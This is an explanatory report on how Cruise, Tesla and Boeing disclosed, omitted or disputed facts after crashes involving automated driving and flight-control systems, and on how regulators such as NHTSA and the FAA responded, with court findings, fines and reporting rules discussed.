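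Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. and, an hour later, the written report that a federal order requires after such crashes. The report's instructions call for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The paralegal who wrote the report did not know about the dragging, and the lawyers who reviewed his draft did not add it. In its ten-day update, Cruise stated that there was nothing new. Some employees later argued that the report only had to describe the collision, a reading that Quinn Emanuel rejected. Cruise included the dragging in its third report, on 3 November, after GM had pressed for it.

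Accounts of the DMV meeting differ. The California DMV (2023) states in its suspension order that the footage it saw ended at the car's first stop and that it learned of the later movement from another agency, which a spokesperson identified to CalMatters (2023) as NHTSA. Several Cruise employees recalled playing the full video with interruptions, but one shared the DMV's recollection. A forensic check of Wood's computer was inconclusive.

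A later exchange slightly supports Cruise's version. On 13 October, Cruise showed the DMV a different video with six camera views. A DMV official reportedly objected that this was not the video they had seen and asked for the nine-camera view. Even if the DMV had seen part of the full video on 3 October, its officials may have missed the ending. Both sides agree that nobody from Cruise told the DMV about the dragging.

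A Cruise employee told the utilities commission about the crash by telephone. According to Kong (2023), the commission analyst who took the call, in *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause*, the employee offered no video and said that the car had stopped immediately. He maintains that he did offer video, and an internal Cruise comment from 10 October, before the dispute began, supports him. The commission had formally requested video and other information on 5 October, and Cruise replied on the deadline two weeks later. Its written answer said that the car had pulled out of the lane but did not mention the woman beneath it, although the attached video showed her.

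Cruise first publicly acknowledged the dragging in a blog post on 24 October, three weeks after the crash and minutes after the DMV suspended its permits. Cruise wrote that the car pulled over "to avoid causing further road safety issues", which was the purpose of the manoeuvre, but did not mention that the software had misjudged the collision. That error first appeared in Cruise's public account in a recall report that NHTSA published on 7 November, five weeks after the crash.

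### Intent to deceive or poor judgement

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It concluded that the evidence "does not establish" an intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, weak coordination, an adversarial attitude to regulators and a basic misunderstanding of a regulated company's obligations to them.

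Its best argument is that Cruise gave the full video to NHTSA and showed it to city agencies on the same day it supposedly hid the video from the DMV. That put p, the chance of exposure in the decision rule A > C + pF, close to 1, so deliberate concealment would have been a very bad bet. One engineer had also pointed out that outsiders could tell the car had moved by comparing footage posted online with video from before the impact.

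There is some evidence on the other side. Employees recalled hearing that a colleague who attended the DMV meeting was relieved that officials had not noticed the dragging, and one remembered the phrase "we dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel replies that relief afterwards does not prove an earlier plan to deceive. That is fair, but Cruise may still have hoped that officials wouldn't ask about the dragging. The team had chosen to discuss it only if officials raised it, and kept to that choice after the video failed.

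Quinn Emanuel conducted the review for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. The review's finding on intent does not cover Cruise's statements to the press, one of which the company's leaders knew was incomplete and did not correct.

In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a federal charge of providing a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" an investigation. The charge seems to contradict the law firm's finding, but its wording covers more than an intent to deceive, and no trial tested the evidence. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California attributes the video's failure to technical difficulties. The charge rests on the written report, which Cruise did not correct in its ten-day update.

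The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023) explains that a company that omits essential facts can break the commission's rule against misleading it, even if the company did not mean to mislead. A regulator with such a rule does not have to prove intent.

### The price of the omission

Cruise's three fines were small, totaling about $2.1 million. Cruise offered the utilities commission $75,000 and ended up paying $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) breaks down as $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, while maintaining, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter, that it had conducted a reasonable review in good faith. The federal criminal case added $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement,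 in which prosecutors hold back a charge as long as the company meets their conditions.

Losing the permits cost far more, but the omission was only one of the DMV's two grounds for suspending them. The other was that Cruise's cars might not respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians. Full disclosure would not have removed that concern, and Cruise would still have faced hostile headlines, probably a recall and perhaps a suspension.

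With prompt disclosure, Cruise might have lost roughly a month of driverless service, assuming regulators accepted its software fix. On 3 October its engineers and safety staff raised the possibility of grounding the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". By 2 November Cruise had developed a software update that, it said, would have kept the car stationary.

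Cruise halted driverless operations in all its markets in late October and recalled 950 cars. CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty* reports that Cruise was still restarting tests in Phoenix, Houston and Dallas when NHTSA announced its penalty, almost a year after the crash. The safety concern alone would have caused some of that delay. But if the omission added even a few months without driverless service, they would probably have cost Cruise more than the fines.

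Vogt resigned in November 2023, and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce the following month. It also reportedly settled with the injured woman, according to ABC7 News' *Cruise fined for delaying report on SF robotaxi dragging incident* (2024). In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business and moved to fold Cruise into its own work on driver assistance. GM gave two commercial reasons, the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. The long interruption probably made both worse.

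### Who else held the video

A company that writes its own account of a crash chooses which facts to include. Cruise's staff kept answering the question in the headlines, which was who had hit the woman first. Their answer was true and favourable to Cruise. A regulator who had only a phone call or a written summary had little reason to suspect that the robotaxi had moved again.

After watching the full video, city officials asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise confirmed that it was. NHTSA requested the video and, after viewing it, discovered that Cruise's written reports were incomplete.

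Penalties for omission can deter a company only if someone can discover what it left out. If nobody outside Cruise had obtained the video, Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA might have passed as complete, and the company would have had no reason to fear a fine. Cruise also amended four reports on other crashes to add detail, which suggests that incomplete reports could go unchallenged when no regulator was looking closely.

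Even the full video could show only that the car had moved. The evidence that the software had mistaken a frontal collision for a side impact was in Cruise's own data, and a bystander could not have filmed it.

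## Tesla, driver error and the missing crash data

Unlike Cruise's robotaxi, a Tesla running Autopilot has a driver whom the company can blame for a crash. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it and remains responsible for the driving. For years Tesla argued successfully that the driver was at fault in such crashes. But in August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami assigned the company a third of the blame for a death. The victims' lawyers had spent more than a year trying to get crash data that was on Tesla's servers.

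### The crash in Key Largo

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S along a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot had limited the car to 45 mph, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph, and the automatic steering stayed on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died. Her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, survived with severe injuries.

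The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts the two sides largely agreed on before trial. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alert and never braked. Autopilot shut off 1.65 seconds before the impact, with no reason given. McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in the three months he had owned the car. After a strikeout, he would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and continue with Autopilot on. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access.

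Tesla told drivers in the owner's manual to use the automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but its software still let McGee switch it on where he was driving.

### The driver's admission and Tesla's defence

McGee told the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking." He told the police that he had dropped his phone, looked down and run the stop sign. He later testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving. He also testified that if he had been watching, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, which takes 11 seconds to cover at 62 mph.

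He also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle and that he thought its braking and warning systems had malfunctioned. His admission therefore covers his own conduct and his duty as a driver. He was in no position to judge Autopilot's design, so his admission is not evidence that it was well designed.

Tesla treated the admission as a full explanation. In *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024), first published on X in December 2023, it wrote that McGee "took responsibility", that he had been pressing the accelerator, and that the car had displayed a message that cruise control would not brake. After the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, because no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator.

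Much of the evidence supports Tesla here. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone and hit the Tahoe even without Autopilot, as other drivers have run the same stop sign without it. One expert, the engineer Alan Moore, never gave a firm opinion that the automatic emergency brakes should have engaged. The other, Mary Cummings, argued that McGee had become complacent because he trusted the car to cover for him, but McGee did not testify to that. She had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers.

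Tesla's account of its warnings is less persuasive. The company counts one audible and four visual alerts in the last 75 seconds. But according to the pretrial order, the cruise control message appeared 66 seconds before the impact, and McGee received nothing more until Autopilot shut off. If both accounts are right, most of the warnings came about a mile before the junction.

Tesla also argues that the plaintiffs never identified a 2019 car with all the features they wanted: a geofence to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads, a camera to check the driver's attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. That may be true of the full set, but General Motors had been selling Super Cruise since 2017, a system that monitored the driver with a camera and worked only on mapped highways.

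Safety agencies also criticised Autopilot's design. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB, the independent accident investigator, recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for and monitor drivers better. Tesla did not respond. The road-safety regulator NHTSA later concluded that Autopilot's controls "did not sufficiently ensure driver attention". That finding was not specifically about McGee's crash, but his 23 strikeouts fit it well.

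### The collision snapshot

The best record of what Autopilot had detected was a file that Tesla calls a collision snapshot. After a serious crash, the car's computer sends its camera and sensor data to Tesla in this file. The company can then use the data to make a video showing what the system detected and what path it was planning.

Tesla maintained throughout the pretrial exchange of evidence that it had never received a complete snapshot from McGee's car. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes how that turned out to be wrong. The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data and video in May 2023. Tesla searched its servers using its two usual identifiers, found camera footage and some logs but no snapshot, and concluded that the car had not sent one. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's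 computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. That autumn, their experts recovered the complete snapshot and proof that the car had transmitted it to Tesla after the crash.

*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui in the Washington Post, reports that the file was found by a self-described hacker, known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart. Finding it took only minutes with a copy of the computer's memory. The car had marked its local copy for deletion once Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, which is standard for Teslas. But a software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the server copy.

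The police had tried to retrieve the data earlier, about two months after the crash, when a highway patrol investigator took the computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician there told him that the data was corrupted. The technician later attested that he had never powered on the unit holding the snapshot, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of a deliberate cover-up and asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule against the company without a trial. She refused in April 2025, finding that Tesla had been negligent but not persuaded that it had wilfully withheld the data or tried to destroy it. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing the snapshot. She also found that the delay had not harmed their case on the merits, because they had received everything three months before the trial.

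Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company "clumsy" and told the jury it would never have hidden the file, because the file showed that McGee had time to react. The plaintiffs thought it showed that the car failed to warn him. The file supports both sides. The video made from the snapshot shows the car detecting a vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet, which at 62 mph is 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. McGee had far longer to see the junction. But the car had enough time to sound an alarm or begin braking, and it did neither while planning a path straight through the Tahoe.

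The file helped Tesla as well as hurting it, so Tesla had less motive to hide it than the plaintiffs suggested. But Tesla had published its account of the crash ten months before the snapshot surfaced. That account confidently blamed the driver, although by Tesla's later explanation the company did not then have the best record of what its software had done.

Even if every mistake was innocent, the outcome depended on luck. The snapshot surfaced five and a half years after the crash because a police force had kept the hardware and the plaintiffs could pay for a specialist. Many owners would have lost the evidence within weeks. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson warns that insurers usually write off a badly damaged car, and advises owners to ask for it to be kept until they know what happened. Greentheonly told the Washington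 Post that Tesla has since tightened access so much that he could not extract the same data today. Under the European Union's new product-liability rules, a court can presume a defect when a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence.

### The verdict and the appeal

The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled with the victims. Tesla has to pay only its own share of the compensation, but all of the punitive damages.

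| Award | Jury's figure | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation to Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Compensation to Benavides Leon's estate | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.6 million |

Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of each award, and Hoodline's *Miami judge tells Tesla to pay up in 243 million Autopilot crash* (2026) gives the total compensation, $129 million, before it was divided according to fault. Punitive damages make up 82% of what Tesla owes. If the jury had assigned Tesla 10% of the fault and made the same punitive award, the company would still owe about $213 million. The amount therefore depended far more on the jurors' opinion of Tesla's conduct than on how they divided the blame.

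It therefore matters whether the missing data influenced the jurors. In its motion, Tesla complains that the judge ruled the data dispute irrelevant to punitive damages only after the jury had heard about it at length. She then let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed Tesla had a guilty conscience. An unnamed person familiar with Tesla's thinking told the Washington Post that the dispute probably had a "significant impact on the verdict". Jurors gave no reasons, so nobody can separate their view of Autopilot from their view of how Tesla handled the evidence.

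Blaming the driver was still a reasonable bet for Tesla. The company had won two earlier trials over alleged design flaws and settled at least four other cases. According to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026), it turned down a $60 million settlement in this one. Leaving aside legal fees and the effect on other cases, that refusal made financial sense if Tesla put its chance of losing $243 million below about 25%.

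In February 2026, Judge Bloom rejected Tesla's request for a new trial, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in July with three other trade associations, argues that the judgment would punish companies for adding safety features that a reckless driver might misuse. It also points out a real trade-off, since a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing and may be hit from behind.

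Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, also asked the court to reverse the judgment. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that, if the court does not reverse it, they want punitive damages capped at three times the compensatory damages. The cap would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and Tesla's total to about $170 million. The Chamber's case page still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

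### Why driver error fits almost every crash

Engineers classify Autopilot as a Level 2 system, which means that it can steer, accelerate and brake but that the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. A crash then usually requires two failures. The system mishandles a hazard, and the driver fails to step in. If s is the chance of the first and d is the chance of the second given the first, the chance of a crash per hazard is

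s × d

Suppose, with invented figures, that the system mishandles one hazard in 1,000 and that drivers miss one in 50 of those. There will be one crash for every 50,000 hazards. If the vendor monitors drivers better and they miss only one in 100, the number of crashes halves. In either case, a driver failed to intervene in every crash, so "driver error" is accurate each time but doesn't show whether the vendor could have prevented half of the crashes.

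Except in crashes that happen too fast for even an attentive driver to prevent, the vendor can cite a conventional cause that is true, familiar to police and courts, and often confirmed by the driver. The extra loss from later exposure, F in the decision rule, is normally low because the driver did make the mistake.

The same formula can be used in Tesla's defence. Safety depends on the product of s and d, so a system that makes drivers somewhat less attentive can still save lives if it handles enough hazards by itself. Tesla reported one crash for every 4.85 million miles driven with Autopilot in late 2022, compared with one for every 1.40 million miles in its cars without it. But the comparison is weak because drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway.

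The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it, which protects the system and the company behind it.

The standard example is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, while the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in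 emergency braking whenever the test software was driving.

A county prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of probation. The NTSB also faulted Vasquez, naming her inattention as the probable cause, but unlike the criminal case it listed contributing causes as well. These were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of safety drivers and failure to guard against their complacency, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax oversight.

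McGee fits Elish's idea less well than Vasquez does. He chose to drive at 62 mph in a 45 mph zone, and supervising a test vehicle was not his job. He lacked control only in the narrower sense that he could not know which obstacles the car would brake for. The jury assigned him two-thirds of the blame, which is hard to call scapegoating.

It probably mattered that the people suing were bystanders. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver suing Tesla had been drinking, and the jury cleared the company, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. A jury that blames a driver can award that driver nothing. Angulo and Benavides Leon had done nothing wrong, so jurors who blamed McGee still had to decide whether he alone was responsible.

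### Reporting a crash without assigning blame

A regulator can avoid the argument about fault by asking only whether the system was on. Since June 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes of driverless and Level 2 vehicles. The Verge Today's *Tesla autopilot fsd crash report delay nhtsa* explains that the order applies if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. A company must report such a crash even if the driver was drunk, speeding or looking for a phone.

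The 30-second window also stops a company from using a late shut-off to exclude a crash. In McGee's case, which predates the order, Autopilot disengaged 1.65 seconds before impact, so a rule that covered only systems running at impact would have missed the crash.

The reports prompted a defect investigation in October 2024, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). It examined whether Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance software, could detect when glare, fog or dust had impaired its cameras. A pattern of this kind would not have been visible from any single driver's mistake. The investigation covered an estimated 2.4 million vehicles.

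A report establishes only that the system was in use, so the counts don't show how many crashes it caused. Tesla accounted for 40 of the 43 fatal crashes in one analysis of the data, but it has a very large fleet with driver assistance, and its cars report crashes over a data link that many other makes lack. Some of those 40 crashes were presumably the driver's fault by any standard, and the order was not designed to identify which ones.

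An amendment that took effect in June 2025 narrowed companies' duty to report crashes. They now have five days to report serious crashes, some of which they previously had to report within one day. They no longer have to report a Level 2 crash merely because a vehicle was towed, but they must still report one that involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. The change reduces paperwork on minor crashes, but those reports also help reveal software weaknesses before they cause a death.

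Redaction limits what outsiders can learn from the reports. Companies can claim confidentiality for the software version, the written description of the crash, and whether the car was within the conditions its system was designed for. Tesla has done so extensively. In McGee's case, the entry on operating conditions would have shown that he was using Autopilot on a kind of road that its manual excluded. If all three items are removed, the public record shows that a crash happened with the system on but gives almost no help in working out why.

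The order also depends on companies learning of crashes and reporting them promptly. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) announced that Tesla had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. NHTSA said most of these reports were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. This explanation may well be true, and such a fault would delay reports regardless of who had caused the crash.

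NHTSA followed up on the explanation with *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent that October. It listed more than 100 late reports and asked when Tesla first learned of each crash. The agency also requested a chronology of every system outage since August 2021 that could have affected reporting. Tesla had until 21 November 2025 to respond, and faced penalties of up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million, if it failed to answer fully. NHTSA had previously fined Cruise $1.5 million over incomplete reports under the same order. It does not appear to have published a finding or imposed a penalty on Tesla since the letter.

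One of NHTSA's questions concerned a crash that Tesla had not reported. The crash killed four people, and according to the headline that NHTSA cited, Tesla attributed it to a drunk driver. Tesla had to report the crash only if its software was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact, but in that case the driver's drinking would not have removed the duty to report.

A crash can also destroy the equipment that would have reported it. Senator Markey's office warned in a 2026 letter that when an impact disables a Tesla's data link, the company's automated system receives no data, as has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. Tesla may still learn of the crash from the police, a lawsuit or the news, but by then someone else has usually recorded a cause. Police at the scene can notice a driver's phone more easily than they can examine a software log.

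## Boeing, the FAA and the 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the flight-control software behind the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, followed fixed rules written by engineers and was not AI. But the crashes are an unusually well-documented example of a regulator facing a failure in a system it had approved. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), certifies American aircraft designs and has since begun buying and operating AI. Boeing and the FAA could point to pilots and mechanics, much as Tesla pointed to inattentive drivers.

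Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Much of what outsiders know about the months between the crashes comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after obtaining about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. The report is openly hostile to Boeing and the FAA and has the benefit of hindsight, but it quotes the original emails, letters and presentations at length.

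### One sensor and a repeating command

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack. This is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and if it is too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. When a sensor indicated a high angle during manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

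The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time, so a single false reading could trigger it. Each command lasted up to 10 seconds. Pilots could interrupt and reverse it with their electric trim switches, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go. To end the cycle, they had to cut power to the stabiliser's motor with two other switches. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times.

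*Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, published by BEA, the French accident investigation board, describes the second crash in detail. Shortly after take-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees in less than a second, while the right sensor's never exceeded 15.3 degrees. MCAS used the left sensor's reading. The table shows the stabiliser's position after each command, with lower numbers pushing the nose further down.

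| Event on flight 302 | Stabiliser position |
|---|---|
| Before MCAS activated | 4.6 units |
| First command, 9 seconds | 2.1 units |
| Second command, which the captain reversed before the crew cut the power | 2.3 units |
| Third command, with the power off | 2.3 units (no movement) |
| Last command, about 5 seconds | 1.0 unit |

The captain undid the second nose-down command but never the first, so the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down when the crew cut power to its motor. He was pulling on the control column with about 80 pounds of force. Without the motor, the pilots could move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand, and the aircraft's high speed made the wheel extremely hard to turn. They must have restored the power later, because the electric trim worked again shortly before the end of the flight. MCAS then activated for the last time, and within seconds the aircraft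 was diving.

### The first explanations

Eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false angle-of-attack readings. It accurately described the 10-second commands and the five-second pause, and directed crews to an existing checklist for a "runaway stabilizer", in which the stabilizer moves without a command from the pilots. The bulletin did not mention MCAS. Most MAX pilots had never heard of the system, because in 2016 Boeing had asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA had agreed.

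The bulletin also listed an alert that would appear when the two sensors disagreed, "if the AOA indicator option is installed". The alert was supposed to be standard on every MAX, but because of a software error it worked on fewer than 20% of them. According to the House committee, Boeing had known this since August 2017 and did not tell the FAA or its customers until after the crash. An airline could easily have read the bulletin's wording as a routine note about optional equipment.

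On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive with similar instructions, which also left out MCAS, though a draft had included it. Stephen Dickson, who became FAA administrator the following year, said that an unfamiliar name could have confused pilots in an emergency, when recognising a runaway stabiliser mattered more than diagnosing MCAS. This argument is sensible for pilots already in trouble, but most would have read the directive on the ground, with time to learn what was moving the stabiliser and why it would start again. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the signs of an MCAS failure differed significantly from those of a runaway stabiliser, which made the problem slower to diagnose.

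Boeing explained MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many of them had asked for information. Later that month, its representatives met the union of American Airlines' pilots, whose members were angry that nobody had told them about the system. One Boeing official described MCAS as "just a little bit of software". He also rejected the criticism that a single failure could bring the aircraft down, arguing that "the function and the trained pilot" worked together as one system. If the pilot is the backup, every MCAS crash also involves a pilot who failed to stop it. Tesla's Autopilot also relies on a human as the backup, but its drivers knew that they were supervising an automated system.

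Indonesian investigators published preliminary findings on 28 November. DW's *Crashed Lion Air plane not airworthy* (2018) quotes their conclusion that the aircraft "was no longer airworthy" and should not have kept flying. The investigators had not yet decided whether the automatic nose-down commands had contributed. In its statement on these findings, Boeing listed the airline's maintenance work in detail and pointed out that the investigators had not said whether the pilots used the runaway stabiliser procedure.

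Boeing had some evidence for its emphasis on procedure. The aircraft had suffered the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew had switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. But Boeing also had contrary evidence from a simulator test in late 2012, in which one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, a delay he found "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents but told the House committee that it could find no record of sharing the result with the FAA.

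### Fifteen crashes in thirty years

In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that leaving MCAS as it was would lead to more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths, even with the emergency directive in force. They based the estimate on an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft with a 30-year life, and assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly to an MCAS malfunction.

The FAA expected Boeing to repair the software by July 2019 and let the aircraft fly in the meantime, whereas the estimate of 15 crashes assumed 30 years without a repair. Spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years, 15 crashes is one per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying for the seven months until July would accumulate roughly 230 aircraft-years, so the FAA's figures implied about a one-in-40 chance of another crash before the repair. That is well above the risk that certification standards accept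 from a single defect, but it makes the decision to wait easier to understand than the figure of 15 crashes does.

The estimate depended heavily on the assumption that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly. If half of them failed to, the estimate would be 50 times higher, and the FAA should have expected at least one crash before July. By December the FAA knew of two flights on which MCAS had malfunctioned, one of which had crashed. Two flights are far too few to establish a rate, but they gave little support to the assumption.

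It is unclear how many senior officials knew about the estimate. Staff presented it to a review board at the FAA's Seattle certification office on 11 December. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the estimate's details, and the FAA declined to list who had known. Bahrami briefed two leading members of the committee on 14 February 2019. One of them, its chair Peter DeFazio, later recalled that the FAA had described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off".

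Flight 302 crashed less than a month later. The next day, the FAA told other countries that it had no data to draw conclusions from. By 12 March, China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the MAX, but the FAA announced that its review showed "no systemic performance issues".

On the morning of 13 March, Boeing called Bahrami and showed him the two flight paths, one laid over the other. Boeing's investigator in Ethiopia had also found a part showing that the flaps were up, as they had to be for MCAS to activate. Bahrami told the acting administrator that the FAA needed to ground the fleet, and it did so that afternoon. According to Flightradar24, the worldwide grounding lasted 20 months.

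The FAA had a reasonable case for waiting, since the new crash could have had an unrelated cause and nobody had yet read the flight recorders. However, it had estimated only about a 1% chance of a second MCAS crash between December and March, so a similar crash in that period was a strong reason to doubt the estimate. The FAA would not ground the MAX without evidence that it was unsafe, while the countries that grounded it first wanted more evidence of its safety.

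### Why the FAA was slow to reverse itself

The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work, under a system called delegation. These employees are supposed to represent the FAA's interests while working for the manufacturer. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents believed they had experienced undue pressure.

The Transportation Department's inspector general investigated how the FAA delegated approval of MCAS to Boeing. The FAA at first reserved the right to review the system itself, but late in the process it handed final approval back to Boeing, Insurance Journal reports. Its certification engineers examined MCAS in detail only after the Lion Air crash, when some of them first saw how the whole system worked. According to Courthouse News, the inspector general found that FAA staff involved in flight tests knew Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development,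 but the engineers responsible for certification did not. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020) quotes the inspector general's finding that Boeing had failed to report the "scope and potential safety impacts" of the changes.

An agency in this position has little independent knowledge for challenging the manufacturer's account of a crash, and it can't easily criticise the manufacturer's judgement without admitting that it relied on it. The FAA's emergency directive cited an analysis by Boeing as its basis, and Boeing provided the comparison that led to the grounding.

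In December 2018 Boeing presented its own review of how it had developed MCAS. Its engineers had recognized that one sensor could give a false reading but had left this out of their failure analysis, and they had not repeated that analysis after making MCAS more powerful. Boeing concluded that none of this broke any rule.

The FAA office that oversees Boeing began its own review in January 2019. The review covered the office's certification work as well as Boeing's submissions, so the staff were partly reviewing their own work. Their draft of 8 February found no violation by Boeing and described the lessons as opportunities for improvement that did not "require corrective action". The FAA never completed the report, which it considered overtaken by events after the second crash.

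The draft may well have been right about the rules. In a statement published by AJOT, the committee's leading Republicans also read the inspector general's evidence as showing that the FAA had followed its process, and they blamed assumptions that now needed to be re-examined. The Democratic staff accepted that MCAS might have been compliant and concluded that the process was broken. A finding of compliance clears both the manufacturer and the officials who approved its work, but it leaves the regulator responsible for rules that allowed a dangerous design. In February 2021 the inspector general reported that "much work remains" to fix weaknesses in the FAA's certification guidance and processes (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*).

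Grounding the MAX after the first crash would have been expensive, as 59 airlines were flying 387 of the aircraft by March 2019. Reversing the approval would also have led others, including foreign authorities that relied on the FAA's judgement, to doubt other designs it had certified in the same way. The directive and the planned software update allowed the FAA to treat MCAS as something to improve without withdrawing the original approval.

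No published document shows officials weighing the agency's reputation against safety. They may have believed that pilots could handle the fault. Bahrami defended the decision to let the MAX fly on the grounds that the flight deck was designed to rely on pilots to intervene. He was not at the FAA for most of the MAX's certification and played no part in its approval, so he was not defending his own decision. But he had spent four years at a trade association that represents Boeing and other aerospace companies. An agency's habits of thought can outlast the people who made a decision, and they are hard to tell apart from self-protection in the records.

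Dickson's evidence to Congress shows how hard it is to establish what the FAA knew. At a hearing in December 2019, he said the agency had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash when it assessed the risk. In later written answers, he acknowledged that the FAA had already decided to require a design change to MCAS when it issued the directive. These statements don't necessarily conflict, because an agency can decide to fix a defect before it has established the full cause of a crash. But in the directive, the FAA told pilots only about the checklist, not about the design change.

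Prosecutors charged Boeing in 2021 with conspiring to defraud the FAA over MCAS. A federal judge dismissed the case in November 2025 at the Justice Department's request, after Boeing agreed to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion.

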